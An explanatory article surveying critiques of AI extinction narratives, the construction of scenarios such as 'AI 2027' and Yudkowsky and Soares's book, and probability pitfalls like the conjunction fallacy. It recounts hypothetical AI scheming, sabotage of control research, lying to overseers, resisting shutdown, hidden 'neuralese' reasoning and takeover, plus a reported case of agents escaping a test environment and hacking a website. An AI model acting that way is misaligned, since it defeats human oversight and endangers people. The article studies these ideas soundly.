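# Critiques of AI Extinction Narratives: Hype, Storytelling and the Replies of Risk Researchers

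## What are the AI extinction stories, and who objects to them?

AI extinction narratives are accounts of how advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or leave people alive but permanently without a say in their future. They range from a sentence that company heads signed in 2023 to long scenarios with dates and characters. Philosophers, computer scientists and employees of the leading AI companies tell them. Critics include linguists, sociologists, other computer scientists and some investors, who disagree with one another about many things, including what AI can do.

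### The machines and the vocabulary

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers run a huge amount of text through a network of simple connected units, and an automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network is good at predicting what comes next in a text. Then they train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can confirm as correct, as in mathematics and coding. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages and defines an AI agent as a system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight, using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by creating files or doing things on the web. Many agents today are language models with such tools attached.

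An AI system's builders choose its training, and that training produces its behaviour. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that builds better AI, so that each advance helps produce the next.

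Philosophers such as Toby Ord use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that in arguments about AI, most people use it to mean extinction. Writers on both sides also switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether the terms differ in meaning.

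### The argument the stories dramatise

Under the plots lies a fairly short argument. Condensed from the version that Swoboda and colleagues give, it runs like this:

1. **AI surpasses us.** Developers build systems that outdo people at intellectual work, including the work of designing AI. I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965: a machine that can improve its own intelligence becomes better at improving it, and the gains may then come very fast.
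2. **Its goals are not ours.** People find it hard to state exactly what they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and discovered that this covered his dinner.
3. **It gains power.** Whatever a system's final goal, it will do better with more resources, and it will fail if someone switches it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence: very different goals recommend the same intermediate ones, so a system needs no malice to start accumulating power.
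4. **We cannot stop it.** People notice that something is wrong and try to shut the system down or change its goals. It resists, for the reason just given, and it plans better than they do.

Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. His affiliation is not a drawback for stating the argument at its strongest, but it is a reason to treat the paper's assessment of the critics with some care.

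If the four steps hold, they lead to what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Extinction requires a further claim, that a system in that position would wipe people out, deliberately or as a side effect of something else. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but much less agreement that humanity would die as a result.

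People could also cause a catastrophe by misusing AI, for example to make a lethal pathogen. This would require neither superintelligence nor an AI with misaligned goals. Most of the criticism is about the story of a machine that gets out of control, not this scenario.

### The warnings, 2014 to 2026

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its standard form. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) followed, and a reviewer for the legal-affairs site Lawfare treats them as part of a long line of such works. Until 2023 the readership was fairly specialised.

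In March 2023 more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a global pause in AI development. At the end of May a second group, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, asked the world in a one-sentence statement to treat "the risk of extinction" from AI as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) records the statement's wording and the question it immediately provoked about why people who believed this were building the technology at all. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

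The genre became more narrative in 2025. In April, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario with dated events and two endings, one of them fatal to humanity. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarizes its thesis.

A year later the alarm reached a wider public. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, one of his posts drew 24.1 million views within about two days, according to the count shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Others in the field backed him. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss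 of control "in the very near term". Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, pointed out that the message was old. She reported her colleagues' guesses that it spread this time because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped their test environment and hacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face, which gave people something concrete to picture, and because the public was already uneasy about data centres and jobs. These journalists' theories are untested, but they fit the timing.

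### Who the critics are

It helps to sort the critics by how much ability they attribute to AI, because an objection that fits one critic's view may contradict another's.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, grant the least. They hold that "AI" does not name a coherent set of technologies in the first place. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender describes a language model as a system for modelling which bits of words go with which other bits. Speakers always meet the form of a word together with its meaning, she argues, and so they read meaning into output that has only the form. (This fits the first phase of training well. It has less to offer on the later phase, in which developers reward correct answers.)

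From this viewpoint, the extinction scenarios look like advertising. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna say that p(doom) estimates rest on "fantasy rather than data". Their own example of doom by automation is the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a thief. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) responded to the September wave with a reading list, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, which repeats the book's verdict that the evidence for the scenarios is thin or nonexistent.

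Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the institute where Hanna works, holds similar views. Satyanarayana's *Timnit Gebru* (2026) quotes her calling her own field "corporate-driven and sloppy", with researchers neglecting basic practices such as not testing a system on its training data. If she is right, some reported AI abilities are inflated before anyone tells a story about them. On Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that company heads market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She called the result regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to bind it. With the philosopher Émile Torres, she also coined the acronym TESCREAL for the ideologies they see behind the pursuit of general AI.

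Scholars and writers on technology and media tend to ask who is telling the story and what its wording hides. Eryk Salvaggio, whom Bender and colleagues recommend, disputes the description of OpenAI's models as having "escaped containment". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. These objections don't depend on any particular view of what the systems can do. Even if a program breaks into a website, critics can still ask who set it running and who gains when a newspaper says that it "went rogue".

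The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant much more. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that it will transform economies over decades while people and institutions adapt and keep control. Both also worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Kapoor in its writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

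Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is the hardest critic to classify because he thinks AI may kill people but does not think it will kill everyone. He signed the pause letter in 2023 but declined to sign the extinction statement. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* he wrote of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Within days of Coxon's television appearance, Marcus replied with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Less than a month later, Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported his prediction that AI will cause deaths and that industry self-regulation will not prevent them.

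The critics at the far end are investors, executives and officials who expect a great deal from AI and fear that alarm will bring regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed the fears as a moral panic in a 2023 essay arguing that AI would save the world. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called for attention to present problems rather than speculative predictions. Gebru says the same, but unlike him she wants governments to hold the companies liable under existing law. People in this camp have money or policy at stake, as do the company heads who signed the extinction statement, but these interests don't settle whether either side's claims are true.

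### Three objections that people run together

A critic may object that the extinction claim is false, that its advocates argue for it badly, or that spreading it does harm. Any of these objections can be right while the others are wrong, and each requires different evidence.

Whether the claim is false depends mainly on what future machines will do. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, give some idea of where people disagree about this. They used a group of language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, which they sorted into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral conclusions. When they paired optimists' arguments with pessimists', the two sides disagreed mostly over forecasts and causes and seldom over current facts.

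Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled permanently, are a typical pair. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of the technology. LeCun expects gradual development, with countermeasures developed as each danger appears, as spam filters were after spam. Yampolskiy argues that an existential failure allows no second attempt, and that to guarantee permanent safety, developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it bug-free for a century or more. More data about today's models will not quickly settle their disagreement. But the guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, and Bender and Hanna dispute the view of current technology that LeCun and Yampolskiy share.

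Some critics object that the claim is badly argued, which doesn't show that it is false. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says Yudkowsky and Soares assume what they need to show, because they define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which makes anything intelligent enough a world-shaping agent by definition. The magazine points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them. The Lawfare reviewer is milder and says the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Someone who takes the danger very seriously can accept all of these criticisms. The Asterisk reviewer, who is broadly on the side of AI safety, does not consider drawing attention to the cause enough reason to recommend the book.

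The charge of harm is that talking about extinction has bad effects. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, said in 2024 that the focus on existential threats draws attention away from "things that are really important right now". She also called the threat very unlikely, but her point about attention doesn't depend on that. If talk of extinction does distract from present problems, it does so whether the chance of extinction is nil or one in five, so even an accurate warning can make things worse.

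Marcus makes all three objections in a single essay. He says AI will not annihilate humanity by 2030. He says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from motive to killing everyone. He also says a decade of talk of extinction has made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time. A risk researcher could answer the third objection with investment figures and the second with a better scenario, but would still have to give Marcus a reason to believe the scenario will happen.

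## How is a catastrophe scenario put together?

Marcus's complaint that nobody has explained how a superintelligence would kill everyone is partly about how catastrophe scenarios are written. Anyone who writes one has to describe something that has never happened and choose which parts to describe in detail. Of the two best-known scenarios of 2025, "AI 2027" is nearly all story, with the arguments in boxes and notes, while *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is mostly argument, with one invented story in the middle.

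### "AI 2027", entry by entry

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) call the scenario in *AI 2027* their best guess and write that their "goal is predictive accuracy." They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis move by move, and on comments from more than 100 readers. One of the five authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, then rewrote the text to make it engaging, and the team credits him with "the fun parts of the story".

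"AI 2027" is written in the present tense as a series of dated entries, from "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents" to "2030: Takeover". It follows OpenBrain, an American company that the authors invented to avoid singling out a real one. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, stays a few months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, so each numbered model helps build the next.

| Model | Arrives | What happens in the story |
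|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Speeds up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms by half |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Triples the pace; Chinese spies steal it in February |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Outdoes the best human programmers, with 200,000 copies running at once |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Achieves a year's progress every week and secretly sabotages some of the research on controlling it |
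| Agent-5 | November 2027 (race ending) | Wins the US government's trust while serving Agent-4's ends |
| Consensus-1 | 2029 (race ending) | Replaces the American and Chinese AIs under a peace deal, then kills humanity in mid-2030 |

Charts, a dashboard, notes and boxes explaining the technical ideas make the story look like a forecast. The dashboard changes as the reader scrolls, and for late 2026 it shows 38 gigawatts of AI power worldwide and $35 billion of revenue for OpenBrain. The notes contain sources, doubts and a few jokes, such as the remark that arguably only a few people "actually died" when the AI killed everyone and scanned their brains.

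*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on how a committee votes. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 seems to be working against its makers. The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company managers and officials must decide whether to keep using the model. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect its own interests, Agent-5 makes itself indispensable in Washington, and the American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to begin an arms build-up that fills the world with automated factories. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Staff cut the link through which Agent-4's copies share their thoughts, question isolated copies until their lies contradict one another, and shut the model down. They replace it with Safer-1, a weaker system that reasons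 in English that people can read.

AI 2027 has two endings. Its authors wrote the fatal one first, because it seemed the most plausible to them, and added the hopeful one afterwards. They warn that even the hopeful ending, in which AI development slows down, is not a recommendation. Both endings follow from the same events, in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027 and turns out to be misaligned. There is no ending in which research stalls, and none in which businesses take decades to adopt the technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A reader who considers only whether to race or slow down has therefore already accepted the premises that most critics dispute.

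### A book with a story in the middle

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die (as quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*). According to *Book Review*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the first part of the book makes the basic case for danger and the second tells "a specific sci-fi story" of how disaster might happen. The book ends by calling for an international moratorium on large-scale AI training that states would back with military force.

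The first part relies heavily on parables and analogies. In one parable, birdlike aliens who care deeply about having the correct number of stones in a nest discuss whether other intelligent species would care too. The lesson is that a mind can be clever and still want nothing that people want. A related analogy compares AI training to evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for energy-rich food, but people later invented sweeteners with no calories. Likewise, developers who reward an AI for good behaviour may get a system whose wants match their intentions only while its options are limited.

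"One Extinction Scenario" comes next. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the scenario begins in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable. The engineers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight. An anonymous online review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the line "A new sort of mind begins to think."

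Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they include the Sable story by distinguishing easy calls about the future from hard ones. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the easy call is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. How that happens is a hard call, so they caution that the story is only an example. Their *Resources for Introduction*, the start of a long online supplement, says that the book covers the whole core argument and that the supplement addresses particular questions and objections.

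The argument doesn't need the Sable story. *The Problem*, an essay from the authors' institute, presents the argument as a list of key points and reaches extinction as the expected outcome without any characters. Flaws in the story therefore don't weaken the argument, and a gripping story adds no evidence for it.

Readers who sympathise with the cause disagree about whether the mixture works. The semi-outsider wanted a simple, clear statement of Yudkowsky's case and mostly got one. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes expecting a detailed account of how modern AI systems work and why current safety methods are likely to fail, and being disappointed. Transformer's *Book Review* hopes the book will be a wake-up call but calls it "a chore to read".

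### What critics object to in the writing

One complaint is that catastrophe scenarios mix forecasting with fiction. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes "AI 2027" as "a detailed fictional scenario", which is hard to reconcile with its authors' stated goal of predictive accuracy. An early chart in the scenario compares the computing power used to train GPT-4, a real model, with the figure for Agent-1, an imaginary one. The authors explain in a box that they are mostly extending straight lines on graphs up to the end of 2026, and that what follows is much less certain. But the later prose is no more tentative, and "Most are dead within hours" is written in the same tense and with the same assurance as "AI has started to take jobs".

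Critics also object that a handful of actors stand in for whole societies. When China offers large concessions for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He nods, and the race continues. Foreign allies and protesting employees appear in the story, and Congress even issues subpoenas, but the future of the species depends on ten committee members. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* makes a similar complaint about the book's plan for enforcing a ban. Nuclear powers would have to trust one another to keep their commitments, and China would presumably have to accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research.

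These scenarios also pass quickly over some important steps. "AI 2027" covers the killing of humanity in two sentences, in which the AI releases a dozen "quiet-spreading biological weapons" and triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors. It describes the theft of Agent-2 in much more detail, specifying about 25 servers that each leak roughly 4 percent of the model, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic, and finish in less than two hours. That detail reflects knowledge of computer security, but the scenario offers no similar support for the biology. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for a bioweapon, but an author can discuss whether one is feasible without giving instructions. The book's online supplement is just as brief about the obstacles that remain between today's AI and superintelligence, saying that researchers "will probably surmount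 them".

Catastrophe scenarios sometimes use analogies in place of an explanation of the mechanism. In AI 2027, Agent-4 treats its rules as an annoyance, "like a CEO who wants to make a profit" and obeys regulations only as far as necessary. The comparison makes the behaviour familiar but doesn't explain how training would produce it. One of the scenario's boxes partly fills this gap by tracing the change through seven stages, from a harmless text predictor to a scheming system, in an account it labels speculation. Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies more heavily on analogies, and Asterisk's reviewer complains of "examples that don't quite make sense and premises that aren't fully explained". The book's sweetener analogy has an obvious weakness, because developers can test a model and train it again, whereas evolution never inspected its results. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that testing and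 retraining will be enough, but that is a claim about engineering that the analogy can't settle.

### Two studies of the wider literature

These habits might be quirks of two popular texts. Jascha Bareis and colleagues looked for similar ones in academic work, in a review for the journal *AI and Ethics*. According to their institute's summary, *AI going rogue?* (Human-IST, 2026), they examined how 81 peer-reviewed papers from the databases Scopus and Web of Science define AI and risk, how the papers handle time and probability, and what material and political conditions they assume.

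The reviewers found a fragmented discussion, full of bold claims with little support. Writers often move from existing AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less anything a person can, without saying so. Some foresee a sudden loss of control, an "AGI flash". Few say much about the chips, power supply and companies that any such system would need. From this the reviewers derive an "AI X-risk heuristic" ("X-risk" is short for existential risk). They urge people to look less at the worst conceivable outcome and more at how AI is embedded in society, since every possible AI future starts there.

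The reviewers found other disciplines missing from the debate partly because of where they searched. They acknowledge that critical voices exist and seem to publish outside the two databases. Their point about material conditions is a useful test for "AI 2027", which is a website and so would not appear in their sample. The scenario passes easily for its first two years. It gives AI's share of American electricity, describes chip smuggling, and puts the main Chinese datacentre at a named nuclear power station. From 2028 it gives material constraints much less weight. Governments waive the red tape in special economic zones, and by the end of that year the factories there are producing a million robots a month.

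*Talking existential risk into being* is a philosophical examination of what it calls the Existential Threat Argument, the claim that AI that surpasses human intelligence is possible, if not inevitable, and could lead to human extinction if it is not controlled. The paper draws its method from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his theory, a person who says something in earnest implicitly claims that it is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms they share with the listener. The listener can challenge any of these claims. The paper finds fault with the Existential Threat Argument on all three counts, and warns that the argument could turn AI development into a strategic game that serves the economic interests of a few.

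The claim that the companies are insincere looks weaker after September 2026, at least as applied to their staff. Marcus, who has no wish to flatter the companies, read posts by Coxon and Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee, and concluded that at least some companies really believe what they say about extinction.

### How would it kill everyone?

Marcus argues that even if machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent, and nobody could simply unplug them, an author would still have to show how motive and intelligence would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the *Times Literary Supplement* in 2025 and took its details more seriously than the *New York Times* reviewer had, but still found the argument flawed. On 10 September 2026 he reprinted parts of that review in reply to Coxon. He wrote that the book was the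 best attempt he had seen, but that its account of the extinction itself was weak and unconvincing. He added that people who tell these stories imagine a war between humans and machines while knowing "not the slightest thing about how war works".

A standard formula shows where the gap lies. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes risk as

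R = H × E × V

where H is the probability of a hazard, E the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V how vulnerable that thing is. For extinction, E is about as large as a number can get: all the human life that would otherwise occur between some date in the next decade and the burning out of the sun. Benthall's own complaint is about H, since "AI" is too vague a word to identify a hazard. Marcus's objection is about V. The three terms multiply, so a huge E can't make up for a V that nobody has estimated.

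There is reason to think V is small for most weapons. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, many of them presumably in remote places. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, wrote in *Scientific American* that a little maths shows human extinction is not "that easy".

"AI 2027" stands up to this objection better than Marcus's blanket verdict suggests. It seems to anticipate the arithmetic about survivors, because its drones hunt down the people a plague would miss, such as survivalists in bunkers and sailors on submarines. The scenario involves hardly any war. By 2030 Consensus-1 controls the factories, governments and media, and it no longer needs people. The hard part comes earlier, in 2028, when Agent-5 frightens the American military with reports of new Chinese weapons and the "top brass puts aside their discomfort at taking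 humans out of the loop". The scenario includes this step as a political forecast about how armed forces and governments behave over two years or so, and Marcus's remark about war applies fully to it. Someone who knows how armies buy and test weapons could probably say a lot about the quoted sentence.

Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. The anonymous reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thinks AI could gain control slowly, as people give it more and more of the economy because it is useful. The reviewer finds this at least as plausible as the book's sudden takeover, and harder to stop because it is less dramatic. The "AI 2027" team consider a breakout from the datacentre possible but not the most likely course, because the risk of discovery would outweigh the gains for the AI.

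*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Tsimerman and Critch, 2025) collects scenarios in which all or almost all people die. It sorts them by whether anyone intended the deaths and, if so, who did, such as a state or another institution. Several of the categories therefore do not require a hostile machine. Tsimerman and Critch say they wrote the stories down because policy debates keep returning to the question "but how?", and they present them as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

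### The chess reply

Many risk researchers would say that Marcus is asking for the wrong thing. A beginner playing a chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat her. If she could predict them, she would play as well as the program. On this view, a person's failure to describe how a superintelligence would win is not evidence that it would lose.

This is logically right, but the beginner's certainty rests on an enormous record of games played under fixed rules from equal starting positions. There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and humanity would begin with nearly all the pieces. A chess program that gives up its queen at the start can lose to a strong player. Predicting defeat also leaves most of the question about extinction open, because a player can be checkmated with plenty of pieces still on the board.

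*AI 2027* also makes the chess comparison but does not rely on it. It says that "much of the value of our project would be lost" if it merely asserted that the system's intelligence would find a way to win.

A defender who does rest on it faces a different difficulty. Each time a critic blocks one route, the defender can say that a cleverer mind would find another. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call such arguments unfalsifiable in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which mainly targets Yudkowsky and Soares's book. All three are with Mechanize, and they report that the company's critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a commercial reason to want the argument rejected. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* lists possible errors in their text. Neither their commercial interest nor these possible errors remove the logical problem that if no failed plan counts against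 the claim, the claim gives no information about plans.

Still, the charge applies to only part of the case. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before doomsday was possible, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut it down. Researchers can test for all of these, and a theory that they will grow along with general ability could turn out wrong well before any catastrophe. Nobody can test in advance the last step, in which a system with all those abilities kills everyone. How likely someone finds that step depends largely on how much they think intelligence can achieve without human cooperation.

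### Scenarios as a planning tool

The "AI 2027" team defend their scenario by comparing it to military war games. They concede that predicting superhuman AI in 2027 is like predicting a third world war in 2027, only further from any past case, but reply that the American military still finds it worthwhile to game out a conflict over Taiwan. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had made a trade-off, because a vague statement is more likely to be true but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if that hypothesis is improbable. The team invited readers to write their own version from the point where the story first seemed wrong to them, and announced prizes for the best alternatives.

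In the March 2027 entry of AI 2027, OpenBrain's models stop writing out their reasoning in English and instead pass it along internally as long strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese" and explains the engineering in a box. It says that, to its authors' knowledge, no leading company had yet used the method in its best models, guesses at the reason, and forecasts that the method will become worthwhile by April 2027. It also concedes that if AI systems go on thinking in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would need to be more optimistic. Critics can therefore dispute a specific forecast, and regulators can ask companies whether they use the method. The book's parables offer much less to check, because their subjects, such as birdlike aliens, are invented.

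Undecided readers may get the most from examining a scenario this way. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes how his fellow mathematician Tsimerman left mathematical research for AI safety on receiving a Fields Medal that summer. Gowers then joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because, in his words, "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried about it." A reader who is equally unsure can go through "AI 2027" to the first entry they don't believe and work out why.

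The comparison with war games has a weakness, though. Staff officers can play a crisis many times and learn from the spread of results as well as from any single one. The "AI 2027" team also ran exercises, explored other branches and discarded a complete draft, but "AI 2027" gives readers only one storyline with two endings. If the team published the discarded draft and a few of the exercises that ended differently, outsiders could see how often the story comes out this way.

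## Do vivid scenarios and extinction percentages mislead about probability?

Readers can't tell from a single storyline how likely it is, but they usually come away with an impression of its likelihood. Psychologists showed in the early 1980s that this impression can be predictably wrong. Adding a detail to a story often makes it easier to believe, even though the detail cannot raise the story's probability and may lower it.

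### Why detail persuades

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 article in *Psychological Review*. In their best-known example, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85 percent chose the second option. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

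Another of their experiments comes closer to AI forecasting because the subjects were professionals. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them working analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break, and they rated both events together more than three times as likely as the first group rated the suspension alone. Each participant saw only one question and so had no chance to notice the contradiction, and someone who reads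 one catastrophe scenario is in the same position.

A long scenario can be improbable even when each of its steps is likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. At 90 percent a step, the probability is about 35 percent.

Risk researchers reply that a scenario is only one of many routes to the same outcome. If there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 10 percent, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. This reply is correct, so Tsimerman and Critch's collection of different ways to die supports the case better than a single longer story would.

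But the reply depends on the three routes being independent. If they always occurred together, the total would be 10 percent, and if no two ever occurred together, it would be 30. Most AI scenarios begin with the same steps, in which somebody builds a system far more capable than people and it turns out to be misaligned. Suppose these shared steps have a 50 percent chance, and each route has a 20 percent chance once they have happened. The total is still about 24 percent. If the shared steps have only a 10 percent chance, adding more routes that depend on them cannot raise the total above 10 percent. So a critic who doubts the shared steps has little reason to be persuaded by a long list of routes that depend on them.

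Pessimists and optimists are about equally exposed to this problem, at least among the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied. Across all topics, a pessimistic conclusion rested on 5.85 premises on average and an optimistic one on 5.47. If each premise had a 90 percent chance of being true and the argument needed them all, that difference would make the pessimistic argument about two percentage points less likely to hold. Individual arguments vary more. LeCun reaches his conclusion that catastrophic risks are manageable by three parallel routes, so it can survive the failure of a premise in one of them. Yampolskiy's case that nobody can control superintelligence permanently is one nested chain, so it depends on every link.

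### Yudkowsky on both sides of the question

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about this problem in 2007, long before he co-wrote a book with an extinction story in it. He discussed the Istanbul experiment on the blog Overcoming Bias, and a few weeks later he published an essay there on "generalization from fictional evidence". He complained that people open discussions of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though the films were past cases. A screenwriter chose those events, so they are not evidence, and people who start from them will consider too few other possibilities, even if they insist that it's only a film. By that standard, the Sable chapter of his book is legitimate as an illustration, but readers make the error he described if it leaves them more confident of extinction than the argument had already made them.

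He later named the opposite mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People can make almost any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, giving each a middling probability and multiplying. People who do this tend to forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened, and they are reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 97 percent. They also leave out other routes to the same outcome.

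His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2 percent. Trump's win can't by itself refute that forecast, since events that unlikely should happen one time in fifty. But the reasoning is flawed because a candidate who has survived four stages has shown that the usual obstacles don't stop him, so his chances at the fifth should be well above 50 percent.

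The conjunction fallacy leads people to overestimate the probability of a detailed scenario, while the multiple-stage fallacy leads them to underestimate the probability of an outcome by splitting it into many steps. Someone who knows both can cite whichever suits them. The only protection is to write down each step with its probability, so that others can see where the answer comes from.

### Carlsmith's six premises

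The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and first released it in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that make plans using a realistic model of what power over people would achieve. Each percentage below assumes that the premises listed before it are true.

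| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
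| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5 percent and would add a percentage point or two, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. Because he takes the multiple-stage fallacy seriously, he repeats the calculation with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again gets about 5 percent. The agreement is weak evidence for his estimate, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent and admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

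In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent. He wrote that his probabilities had shifted but gave no reason. Small changes to the premises' probabilities are enough to produce this increase. Raising the two premises he put at 40 percent to 60 percent gives 11.6 percent. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8 percent. When he tried low and high inputs himself, the results ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he says that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

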